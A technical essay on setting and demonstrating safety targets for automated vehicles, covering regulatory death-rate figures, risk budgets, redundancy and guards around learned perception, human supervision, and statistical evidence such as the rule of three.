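| 30 mph | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 60 mph | 8.1 | 3.1 |

At 15 mph in Britain, the limit would allow about 28% more deaths per mile than human drivers cause. The real excess could be larger, because the table uses the national death rate at every speed, and people driving at 15 mph probably kill fewer people per mile than average. A regulator can avoid this by calculating the baseline for the roads and speeds in the operating domain, or by stating the limit per mile.

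The American death rate has also fallen since Koopman and Widen wrote. In 2024 it was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 83 million, which reduces the American margin at 30 mph from 4.1 to 3.6.

### The European Union's figure

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles. A footnote in it suggests the same limit, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, as an "indicative" criterion for bringing such systems to market. The figure covers all causes of death together and draws on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU.

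Manufacturers don't have to use the Commission's 10⁻⁷ figure. They set their own acceptance criteria, taking account of available accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. Their vehicles must be free of unreasonable risk, which the Commission defines as more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations, so the binding standard is parity. The footnote doesn't show how the Commission derived 10⁻⁷ from accident data, so a reader can't tell what margin over European drivers it represents, if any.

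The number of deaths the figure permits depends on fleet size. EU rules have limited this scheme to 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for 3,000 hours a year, the figure would allow 0.45 deaths a year, or about one every two years. For a million vehicles running the same hours, it would allow 300 deaths a year.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March but left the figure unchanged. It mainly added requirements for automated valet parking, where the European Commission wants to lift the limit on registrations first. An hourly figure suits slow vehicles badly. At 10 km/h, one death per 10 million hours is one per 62 million miles, which is worse than the American average for all driving. The new parking requirements are much stricter, capping the speed at 30 km/h and requiring the car to avoid every collision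 with road users or obstacles in its path, including those that cross it or cut in.

### Dividing the total among hazards and functions

The engineer responsible for the brakes can't do much with a limit on deaths from all causes. The developer has to divide the total among hazards, and then among the functions that deal with each hazard. Op den Camp and de Gelder calculate a system's risk by multiplying three quantities for each kind of situation: how often it arises, the probability that it ends in a crash, and the harm a crash does. They then add up the results. A developer who starts from an allowed number of deaths can run the calculation backwards:

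collisions allowed per encounter = deaths allowed per hour ÷ (encounters per hour × deaths per collision)

Here is a hypothetical division of the EU figure, which equals 100 deaths per billion hours:

| Hazard | Deaths allowed per billion hours | How often it arises | Deaths per collision or failure | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 40 | Once in 200 hours | 0.05 | 1 collision in 6,250 encounters |
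| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | 20 | Once in 10 hours | 0.002 | 1 collision in 10,000 encounters |
| Another driver runs a red light | 20 | Once in 500 hours | 0.02 | 1 collision in 2,000 encounters |
| The car's own equipment fails | 10 | Set by the limit | 0.2 | 1 dangerous failure in 20 million hours |
| Hazards nobody has listed | 10 | Unknown | Unknown | None |

The limit for pedestrians allows the car to fail in at most 1.6 of every 10,000 encounters. If the car will hit the pedestrian whenever it fails to detect them, decides wrongly or fails to brake, the total probability of failure is roughly the sum of the three probabilities, as long as they are small. The developer might allow 1.2 failures in 10,000 for detection, 0.3 for the decision and 0.1 for the brakes. The brakes get the smallest share because engineers already know how to make them very reliable, while detecting every pedestrian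 is still hard.

The limits depend on the assumptions behind them. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the developer assumed, deaths from that hazard rise from 40 to 80 per billion hours and the total rises to 140, even though the car performs as specified. The reserve in the last row, meant for hazards the analysts forgot, is too small to cover an error of that size.

The division does not have to match the pattern of accidents that human drivers cause. Human drivers almost never kill anyone because a sensor failed, so any allowance for failed sensors makes the automated car worse than people in that respect. This is acceptable if everyone on the road is safer overall. It would be much harder to justify a division that allowed more cyclists to die than human drivers kill now.

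### What a single total can hide

Koopman and Widen quote an example from the researcher Goodall in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The cars save 900 lives overall, so they could meet a target based on total deaths, but Goodall thinks this may still be unacceptable.

In another of Koopman and Widen's cases, automated cars cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death occurs because a car rolled through a stop sign. In a third, a car runs a red light and kills someone on a marked crossing while its passenger sleeps, as the manufacturer has encouraged him to do. Koopman and Widen want the law to judge the computer driver's negligence as it would a person's, and to hold the manufacturer responsible.

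Negligence is a convincing reason to make the manufacturer pay damages, but a weaker reason to withdraw its cars. A court can award damages for one death while the fleet stays on the road and prevents many others. Still, a good average shouldn't excuse a repeated failure, such as deaths that all happen at stop signs, when engineers know where to look and the company could fix the problem at reasonable cost.

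Regulators also need to check whether an apparent risk transfer is real. Koopman and Widen describe a case in which several crashes at emergency scenes lead to public pressure for a software update before anybody knows whether human drivers do worse in the same situations. The update may still be sensible, but the crashes alone don't show that automation has increased the risk to emergency workers.

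A regulator can keep the total and add a separate limit for each group of road users, equal to the harm human drivers cause that group now. This would rule out Goodall's example. A European ethics report of 2020, cited by Koopman and Widen, recommended that no category of road user face a greater risk than it does with human drivers. Koopman and Widen would also require automated cars to do better than people both in at-fault crashes and in crashes overall.

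Limits on traffic violations need a different basis, because people speed and roll through stop signs so often that matching their violation rate would be a weak standard. The regulator has to decide directly how many violations to tolerate.

### A tenfold gain with no domain worse

Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by relatives of people killed or seriously injured in crashes, proposed a framework called *Safety First, Always* in June 2026. Its central requirement, the "Gain & Guard Rule", sets two conditions for automated vehicles to meet before full commercial deployment. They would have to reduce deaths, injuries and crashes at least tenfold compared with human driving, on an exposure-weighted average across all their operating domains. They would also have to be no worse than human drivers in any single domain.

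Marco Conner, the group's policy counsel, argues in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) that a human benchmark accepts the level of harm that policy should be trying to eliminate. He wants the requirement to rise eventually to 100 times safer, and notes that commercial aviation is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger mile. Conner attributes that difference to governance, not to driving being inherently riskier. This overstates what rules can achieve, because airliners have professional crews and don't have to avoid pedestrians.

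Andrew Miller, who contributed to the framework, argues in Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) that the tenfold requirement is realistic because Waymo already meets it. Waymo's figures support this only for the most serious crashes. Miller cites reductions of 94% in serious-injury crashes and 82% in all injury crashes, or margins of about 17-fold and 5.6-fold. The 68% reduction that IIHS found in police-reported crashes is only a 3.1-fold margin. Since the proposal covers deaths, injuries and crashes, Waymo would not meet the requirement on these figures. Even the serious-injury result is uncertain, because in Waymo's latest data it is based on about three crashes, and the true margin could be as low as sevenfold.

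A tenfold reduction in all crashes may also be impossible while people still drive most of the other cars. If human drivers are at fault in half of their crashes, an automated car that never caused a crash would still have to avoid 80% of the crashes that other people would otherwise cause to meet the target. A tenfold target makes more sense for serious injuries and for crashes in which the automated car is at fault, with a smaller reduction required for crashes overall.

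Holding back a system that falls short of the target can lead to many avoidable deaths. In the earlier example, automated cars drive a tenth of American miles, on which human drivers would cause 4,000 deaths a year. A system four times as safe as people would save 3,000 lives a year, all of which would be lost if it were kept off the road for a year. A system ten times as safe would save 3,600, or 600 more each year, so the requirement would have to bring that system forward by five years to make up for the loss.

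To limit this drawback, Families for Safe Streets proposes five stages of certification, from simulation to full deployment, with regulators deciding when a company may advance. Miller reports that systems two or four times as safe as people could operate in supervised pilots. This would let companies gain experience and keep the market open to Waymo's competitors, but the number of lives saved would still depend on how large the pilots are allowed to become.

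The regulator would also have to define the average precisely. Suppose a company does 90% of its driving on roads where people crash once per million miles, and its cars are 20 times as safe as people there. It does the other 10% on streets where people crash five times per million miles, and its cars are no safer than people there. Averaging the two safety factors by mileage gives a factor of about 18. But over ten million miles, human drivers would have 14 crashes and the automated cars about 5.5, so the cars are only about 2.6 times as safe overall. The company would also meet the second condition, since its cars are not worse than people anywhere. The rule should therefore compare total harm instead of averaging the factors.

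### Testing every domain separately

Miller acknowledges a statistical problem with requiring that no domain be worse than human driving. The more finely a regulator divides the roads, the fewer crashes each part has, and the more chance affects the result. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes. If the regulator treated Austin as a separate domain and simply compared the rates, those two crashes would disqualify Waymo there.

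False alarms become likely when there are many domains. Suppose that there are 20 domains, that human drivers would have four crashes in each over the distance covered, and that the automated cars are truly twice as safe in every domain. The automated cars would still be 66% likely to have more than four crashes in at least one domain. If they were ten times as safe, the probability would be only about 0.1%. A system that meets the tenfold requirement is therefore unlikely to fail the other condition through bad luck, but one that is only twice as safe often would.

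The regulator could instead intervene only when chance is an unlikely explanation, for example at nine or more crashes where human drivers would have four. This nearly eliminates false alarms for the car that is twice as safe, but a car twice as dangerous as people would go undetected 59% of the time. With enough driving in the domain for human drivers to have 40 crashes, a similar test would almost always detect a car that dangerous.

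No fleet could soon show with statistical confidence that it meets the condition for deaths. Even with no deaths, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles in a domain to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than average American drivers, or 5 billion miles for 20 domains. For injury crashes, about 800,000 miles without one would be enough, based on the human rate in Waymo's cities.

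Miller therefore proposes judging each domain on injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations. This is a sensible fix, although injuries and violations are only indirect evidence about deaths. He also wants states to agree in advance on a common list of domains and on how much data each needs before its record counts. The framework already includes a scheme in which repeated traffic violations, such as passing stopped school buses, lead to a review, then suspension and finally loss of the permit.

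Comparing domains doesn't by itself prevent risk from shifting from one group of people to another. Within a single city, a large safety gain for car occupants could still hide a loss for pedestrians. According to Miller, the framework would also require developers to show that their systems detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility aid. This addresses one important cause of unequal risk, but a car can detect a pedestrian and still fail to give way.

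### Britain's decision to set no number

In Britain, a respondent to the government's call for evidence and a participant in its workshops suggested a numerical standard: automated vehicles could be required to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to perform as well as the safest few per cent of them. The Department for Transport considered this but did not include such a number in its draft principles in June 2026.

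The Department argues that showing compliance with a numerical target would take a lot of evidence. Britain has no large fleet of self-driving vehicles, and the planned pilots will be too small and too local to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. A benchmark would also be hard to find because risk varies between types of road, official statistics may not include every collision, and problems with data collection at some police forces have made local comparisons unreliable. The Department adds that collision figures arrive too late to help the Secretary of State decide whether to authorise a vehicle. techUK supports basing the principles on behaviours instead of numerical targets.

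These are good reasons not to make a collision rate a condition of authorisation, but they don't justify having no number. Officials will need a benchmark for the annual assessment that the Automated Vehicles Act requires, however poor the police data are. If they don't say beforehand what result would be good enough, they can decide that after seeing the figures.

The lack of evidence is also less serious for some outcomes than for others. A pilot of 100 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would cover 4 million miles annually. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes at the rate for the American cities where Waymo operates. If the automated cars had seven, the probability of seven or fewer at the human rate would be about 2%. Britain's rate may well be lower, which would make the pilot take longer. The pilot could test a claim that the cars halve injury crashes,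 but it could not show a 10% improvement or establish anything about deaths.

Developers need numbers to divide risk among hazards and functions, so if the government doesn't supply a total, each company will choose its own, and the public may never learn what it was. Op den Camp and de Gelder argue that safety assessments need clear acceptance criteria, and that authorities want results they can explain to politicians and the public. They concede that turning "competent and careful" into numbers remains difficult. In one method they describe, expert assessors judge people's driving, and researchers derive acceptable ranges from their opinions. Researchers have so far tried this only for the distance between cars on a motorway.

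A number set too early could be wrong, and companies might treat it as all they need to achieve. Britain could limit both dangers by publishing a provisional target for use in design and annual review, with a date for revising it, while still authorising vehicles based on how they behave. The EU's footnote is a precedent for a published number that manufacturers can depart from if they justify their alternative.

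## Designing for reliability above the human level

The example budget allows pedestrian detection 1.2 failures in 10,000 encounters, but the developer still has to build a detector that good. Engineers routinely make brakes and pressure trips more reliable than that. Software that learns from examples needs different methods to beat people at a task of judgement, but the rest of the system can mostly use established ones, because engineers have long built reliable systems around parts they could not trust.

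### What a learned function lacks

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe conventional assurance as building enough confidence that a system has few or no faults that a feasible amount of testing can provide the remaining assurance. The developer shows that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the finished system meets the specification, and that nothing else in the system can cause harm. This works when the specification is complete, the critical parts are simple enough to verify, and hardware failure rates are known from experience.

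A learned perception function has none of these advantages. Nobody can write down what makes a set of pixels a pedestrian. Alves and colleagues consider this kind of difficulty arguably the most important reason for using machine learning, so more careful engineering would not supply the missing specification. Developers use training examples instead, and they need so many that they often have another AI system label them, which adds errors.

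Engineers can't verify the function piece by piece either, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights, and no separate part handles pedestrians in rain, for example. A successful test is also weaker evidence about similar cases than it is for a mechanical part. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but researchers have made a classifier give a completely different answer by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Bloomfield and Rushby report that techniques for ruling this out so far work only on relatively simple systems, not on a self-driving car's object detector.

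A detector's miss rate depends on what is in front of it, whereas a relay wears out at about the same rate in any control cabinet. Retraining the detector also makes it a different component from the one whose failure record the developer has been collecting.

Learned decisions are easier to control than learned perception, because engineers can write down some of what a car must never do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas, gives the distance a car must keep to stop in time, and a simple program can check every planned manoeuvre against it. The formulas don't determine how fast to pass a school, and the check works only if the perception system locates the other vehicles correctly.

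All these gaps would exist even if the car only had to match people. Conventional methods fall short because nobody can fully specify or inspect the learned part, and because the permitted failure rate is too low to establish by testing alone. Requiring the car to be safer than people lowers that rate further, which makes it even harder to establish by testing.

### From missed frames to accidents

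Suppose a detector makes 10 decisions a second and misses an object once in 1,000 decisions. If there is always an object to detect, it misses 36 times an hour:

10 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 36

Many misses last a tenth of a second and the object is still there to be detected in the next frame, so the car does not have 36 accidents an hour. A tracker, the program that links detections over time, can keep following the object through a short gap. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses and five more lead to a crash, so the detector has to miss the car 14 times in a row.

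Raising the miss rate to the 14th power gives one chance in 10⁴², which is just as misleading as the 36. This calculation assumes that misses in different frames are independent, but if glare or an odd shape makes the detector miss the obstacle in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. The table compares three hypothetical detectors that all miss one frame in 1,000, in a car that meets such an obstacle once every 200 hours.

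| How the misses occur | Chance of missing all 14 frames | Resulting failures |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 1 in 10⁴² | Practically never |
| Each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another | 1 in 3,900 | One in about 790,000 hours |
| The detector misses one obstacle in 1,000 throughout and finds the rest in every frame | 1 in 1,000 | One in 200,000 hours |

A test that scores each frame separately would rate all three detectors equally. If the obstacle were a pedestrian, the third detector's failure rate would be more than eight times the limit of 1.2 failures in 10,000, and the second's would be twice the limit.

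Simulations also suggest that the length of a detection gap matters more than the detection rate. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection rate for the vehicle ahead above about 75% did not reduce collisions further, while the length of the gaps had a much larger effect. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports motorway simulations in which the perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds (four frames at 10 frames per second), and the car crashed in 27.3% of runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 seconds late.

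Whether a miss causes harm also depends on the traffic. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) multiply the rate of severe misses by the chance of being in a situation where a miss would cause a collision. They put that chance at about 20% on German motorways, where human drivers have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours. For software to have only one severe accident in a million hours, it could make a severe miss at most once in 200,000 hours.

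Oboril and colleagues also tested a published detector that used only lidar (laser ranging) on 1.4 hours of recordings. It made three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. They counted each frame as a separate miss and calculated one severe collision every 0.4 hours. Counting three misses instead gives one every 2.3 hours, an interval almost six times as long. Both rates are more than 50,000 times worse than that of human drivers. The researchers had assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still, and they expected a real car with several kinds of sensor to do far better. Waymo's crash rates have since confirmed that expectation, though engineers can't tell from crash rates alone which part of the design made the difference.

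The calculation should also include false detections. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) estimate how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error. Between 65% and 93% of the errors they examined fell below their thresholds for a critical error. In one recording, a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds, but avoiding it would have taken only moderate braking. In another, a vehicle that did not exist stayed in the tracker for 19 seconds, and reacting to it would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h. A developer can suppress false detections by requiring three consecutive detections before the car brakes, but at 60 km/h the car travels another five metres in the meantime.

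A system can detect an object and still fail to respond to it correctly. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, so the tracker never correctly predicted her path. A measure that counts missed objects might have scored most of those seconds as successes.

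A safety case therefore needs a separate argument that connects errors in single frames to errors over sequences of frames. *The missing link* (2021) proposes one in which the developer defines each hazard as a pattern of errors over time, then bounds the probability of that pattern using the probabilities of its single-frame errors. An unjustified assumption that these errors are independent would weaken the argument most in the second step.

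### Two channels and the failures they share

Engineers usually make unreliable parts safer by using two of them. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, either can do the job alone, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, the probability is:

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.000051

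The two channels fail together 51 times per million demands, and 50 of those failures come from shared causes. Adding the second channel therefore makes the system about 20 times as reliable, instead of the 1,000 times expected if the channels failed independently. A third channel exposed to the same causes would only reduce the joint failures from 51 to 50 per million. Cutting the proportion of each channel's failures that come from shared causes from 5% to 1% would reduce them to 11.

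The standard IEC 61508 formula for two redundant channels, set out in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), has the same structure. It squares the term for independent failures but not the term for shared ones. Engineers can base the shared fraction, known as beta, on operating experience for conventional equipment, but a newly trained pair of detectors has none. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) derives beta values for conventional equipment from operating experience in the petroleum industry.

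Two detectors can also fail together when neither contains a fault, because some scenes are hard for any detector. Suppose 99% of pedestrians are easy, and each detector misses one in 10,000 of them. The other 1% are hard, and each detector misses 9% of those. Each detector then misses about one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Even if the two make their mistakes independently on any given pedestrian, both miss:

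0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.09² = 0.000081

That is 81 in a million, although different teams may have built the detectors from different data. It still counts as common-cause failure under the IEC definition that Rausand and Lundteigen quote in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse perception systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they object that nobody can feasibly demonstrate independence or say how much a particular pair gains. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes measuring the reliability of several detectors together, object by object. This would help a developer find pairs that fail on the same people, as long as the test data contain enough hard cases.

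Using different kinds of sensor removes some shared causes of failure. For example, low sun can blind a camera while radar keeps measuring distance. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two kinds of fault that can defeat this protection. Software may freeze or delay the data before the car combines them, or bad weather may coincide with a worn or misaligned sensor and produce errors that look like ordinary clutter.

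The figure of 51 in a million assumes that the car brakes when either channel detects something. Requiring both to detect something reduces false alarms, but the car then misses nearly twice as many pedestrians as it would with one channel.

### Restricting the operating domain

If most joint failures come from hard cases, avoiding those cases can improve reliability more than adding another channel. In the example with easy and hard pedestrians, suppose the operator keeps the cars away from nine-tenths of the hard ones, perhaps by suspending service in heavy rain. With the same detectors, joint failures fall from 81 to about 8 in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated AI perception.

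A restriction fails when the car leaves its permitted domain without detecting that it has. A map can keep a car out of a district, but not out of a new construction zone or a road that has just flooded. The car has to recognise these with its sensors, and the conditions it should avoid may impair those sensors. Restrictions also reduce the benefit of automation, because a robotaxi that stops running in heavy rain leaves those journeys to human drivers. A safety target that covers only the robotaxi's remaining miles doesn't count what happens on those journeys.

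### A simple guard over a complex controller

A guard is a small program or device that checks what a complex controller is doing and overrides it when necessary. Engineers can specify and verify the guard by conventional methods even if they can't verify the controller. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this approach closely resembles older methods for using commercial software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

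A guard works best when it can measure the danger directly. Suppose an AI controller runs the pressure vessel's feed and lets the pressure reach its limit once a year, twice as often as before. A separate trip with its own sensor and valve fails once in 10,000 demands. The plant then has one unhandled overpressure in 10,000 years, compared with one in 2,000 under the human operator. This makes it five times safer, even though the AI is worse than the old arrangement at keeping the pressure down. The same applies to an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a block of airspace, because ordinary navigation equipment can detect when it is about to leave.

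On a road, the guard needs the positions of people and vehicles. If it takes them from the AI's perception system, it will also miss any pedestrian the AI misses and approve a path that hits her. If it uses its own simple, verifiable sensing, it covers fewer hazards. American rules will require automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Tests by the American Automobile Association, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite, found existing versions somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against side collisions at junctions.

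A third possibility is to monitor the detector itself. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a detector's internal activity over several frames to recognise when it is probably missing an object. This monitor distinguished failures better than an otherwise matched one that used a single frame at a time. Such a monitor can make a detector more useful, but its own reliability rests on statistics from recorded drives, so it does not provide the verified final protection that makes a guard valuable.

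A guard can also cause accidents. Suppose the controller does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and the guard stops 99% of these actions, so one gets through every 100,000 hours. The guard also brakes hard for no reason once in 100 hours, and one in 1,000 of those stops injures somebody in the car behind. The false alarms cause as many accidents as the dangerous actions the guard misses. If engineers make the guard sensitive enough to stop 99.9% of dangerous actions, but false alarms rise fivefold, the accident rate rises from one in 50,000 hours to about one in 20,000.

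### Layers of protection

Bloomfield and Rushby propose putting several layers between the AI and an accident, as nuclear plants do. In a plant, a control system keeps operation efficient. If conditions drift too far, a limitation system brings them back while the plant keeps running, and if that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's safety target with strong assurance. The other two systems keep disruptive shutdowns rare.

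Their paper compares eight arrangements for AI systems. The main steps, with weaknesses drawn from their discussion, are:

| Arrangement | Assurance of the whole | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI perception and control alone | None | Nothing stops a wrong action |
| With a verified guard that uses the AI's perception | None | The guard can't protect people whom perception misses |
| With a second, different perception system contributing to the same picture of the road | Weak | Hard scenes can defeat both systems |
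| With a conventionally engineered emergency backup as well | Strong | The backup may intervene abruptly or fail to cover a hazard |

The layers can cooperate, for example, when the main system detects an object on the road, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency backup can't classify the object and would brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer, which treats every unidentified object as an obstruction, could change lanes early and make the emergency stop unnecessary.

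The "strong" in the last row depends on the backup covering the hazards that matter. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this needs careful justification for a self-driving car, where software without machine learning can build only a crude picture of the surroundings. They suggest several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions, such as radar and emergency braking in traffic or cameras that look further ahead on a highway. A separate detector would choose between them, and if it made an error, the wrong backup would be in charge. So far this is a research proposal. Layering can already deliver better-than-human reliability where a simple device can recognise the danger, as in the pressure vessel, but safety on a city street still depends heavily on learned perception.

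### When stopping is the fallback

Every guard needs a safe state to put the system into. For a failed train, that usually means stopping. A pressure vessel can have its feed cut off, and a reactor can be shut down, though Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a full shutdown may itself be complicated and need experts. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, so aviation has relied on handing control to a pilot.

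Whether a car can safely stop depends on where it is. The stalled robotaxis in Wuhan left passengers on an expressway. In San Francisco, the city has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. In a separate accident there, a human driver's car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her several yards. She would have been better off if it had stayed still, whereas the passengers in Wuhan needed their cars to get off the road. A fallback therefore needs some perception and judgement of its own, and it has to keep working after the failure that triggered it. Giving it separate power, sensors and computing removes some causes of failure that it could share with the main system.

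### A person as the second channel

Developers often add a human supervisor to catch the software's failures. In a reliability calculation, the supervisor is another component, whose probability of failure depends on how much time they have to respond and how the software behaves when it isn't failing.

Many failures in a car leave a human supervisor too little time to step in. In the example of the stopped car, the tracker loses the obstacle five frames before a crash becomes inevitable, which is half a second at 10 frames a second. A missed object also triggers no warning. The supervisor would have to watch the road as closely as a driver and distrust the software before it had visibly done anything wrong. A plant operator with half an hour to diagnose a fault is a much more reliable backup.

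Attention also declines during long periods of watching, an effect known as the vigilance decrement. More reliable software can make this worse, because the supervisor has less to do. Suppose the software fails once every 100 hours and its supervisor catches 95% of the failures, which leaves one accident every 2,000 hours. An improved version fails once every 1,000 hours, but the supervisor now expects nothing to happen and catches only half of the failures, so there is still one accident every 2,000 hours. This possibility is a reason to measure the software and supervisor together again after every major upgrade.

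Software can also lead an attentive expert to the wrong answer. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested an early-warning tool for hospital patients. According to the researchers' own account in AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. The researchers measured how well these ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without the AI's predictions, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% means that participants worried more about the stable patients than about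 the emergencies.

The participants had handled many of those same cases easily without the AI. Showing them the patient data behind a prediction did not significantly change the result. Almost all the participants were students reviewing records instead of treating patients, so experienced staff caring for patients might resist bad advice better. Still, the study undermines any calculation that assumes the person and the software fail independently.

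Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes the opposite case, that an imperfect AI can improve safety because it makes different mistakes from people. He was responding to a study that judged AI models unsafe for use in laboratories because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and the AI notices 70%, and their errors are independent, both miss only 6%:

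0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

Pairing a person with the AI would cut missed hazards from 20% to 6%. Radpour's argument is theoretical, and he acknowledges that the danger is greatest when people defer to a wrong AI. By his figures, the AI misses 30% of hazards. If people relax and notice only a third of those, the pair misses 20%, the same as the person working alone. If they notice more than a third, the AI still helps.

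Hospital data offer some support. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, followed 9,938 patients at one hospital. When an AI warning prompted staff to act, the share of patients who needed a rapid-response team or intensive care, or whose heart or breathing stopped, was 10.4 percentage points lower. The study was not a randomised trial, and staff decisions affect the first two outcomes, but it did measure a tool in real use.

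The two positions are compatible if the person keeps doing the task. A car that brakes when the driver overlooks a pedestrian adds a second check that does not tire. If the machine drives instead, the person has to monitor it, which people do badly. In advisory systems, asking for the person's judgement before showing the AI's answer should help keep the person's errors different from the AI's. Morey and colleagues recommend that organisations test people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, badly and very badly, without averaging the results. An engineer could estimate the supervisor's failure probability from the cases where the AI does badly or very badly, because the system needs a supervisor only in those cases.

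### Whether more data would be enough

Others think most of these measures are needed only temporarily, and that a developer should train one large network "end to end", from sensor data to steering and braking, and keep adding data until it drives better than people. The developer would then not have to specify a separate perception system or risk errors in hand-written rules.

There is good evidence that learned driving systems improve with scale. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) lists several studies in which driving models improved steadily as training data grew. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that collision rates in simulation also improved steadily with more data, both for a model that imitated recorded driving and for one that learned by trial and error. The second model had far fewer collisions and got 99% of the way to its goals on average. Waymo's record also shows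 that a vehicle can be safer than the average driver without a complete written specification of what it has to recognise. But Waymo's cars drive in restricted areas, so the record does not show what learning alone can achieve.

Steady improvement from adding data can still be too slow. These studies mostly find a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data divides the error by the same factor. If that factor were two, making collisions 1,000 times rarer would take about ten billion times as much data, but if it were ten, it would take only 1,000 times as much. The trial-and-error model had also nearly stopped improving by 10,000 training scenes, so more scenes of the same kind would probably have added little.

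Rare situations are a harder test. *OpenLongTail* (2026) tested two end-to-end models in simulated events involving complex junctions, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones. Before any extra training, Alpamayo R1 collided in 58.8% of the events and the later Alpamayo 1.5 in 61.1%. These results show that a capable general model can be far from reliable in the cases that decide whether it meets a strict target. They don't establish that the models are worse than people, because the comparison included no human drivers, and the researchers chose the events for their difficulty and seem to have used only a few of each kind.

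To justify relying on data alone, a developer would have to show that collisions in rare and severe situations fall as fast as collisions overall, that attentive human drivers do worse in the same situations, and that new versions keep the abilities of old ones. Guards could provide some of this evidence. If an unchanged guard in an unchanged domain had to intervene once in 1,000 hours with one version of the software and once in a million hours with a later one, more data would have made most of the guard's interventions unnecessary. Situations the guard cannot detect would still need separate tests. The developer could then justify removing the guard if its false alarms caused more harm than its remaining interventions prevented.

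## Showing that the target is met, before and after deployment

Once a regulator has set a target and a developer has designed a system for it, somebody has to show that the system meets it. The most direct evidence is a long record of operation with few or no failures. How long the record must be depends on the target, the confidence the regulator wants, and how many failures occur.

### The rule of three

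If a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* reaches 3. After *n* miles without a death, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is therefore:

upper limit = 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. By Koopman and Widen's figures, American drivers cause one death per 74 million miles, so a fleet has to drive about three times that far, 222 million miles, without a death to show that it matches them. If one person dies along the way, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.74, and the fleet has to drive about 351 million miles in total.

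| Human baseline | Parity, no deaths | Parity, one death | Twice as safe, no deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death per 74 million miles (US) | 222 million miles | 351 million | 443 million |
| One death per 192 million miles (Britain) | 575 million miles | 911 million | 1,150 million |

The 95% means that a fleet exactly at the limit would cover 222 million miles without a death only one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the fleet is safe enough. Safer fleets also often fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as American drivers has only a 22% chance of passing, and even a fleet ten times as safe fails about a quarter of the time.

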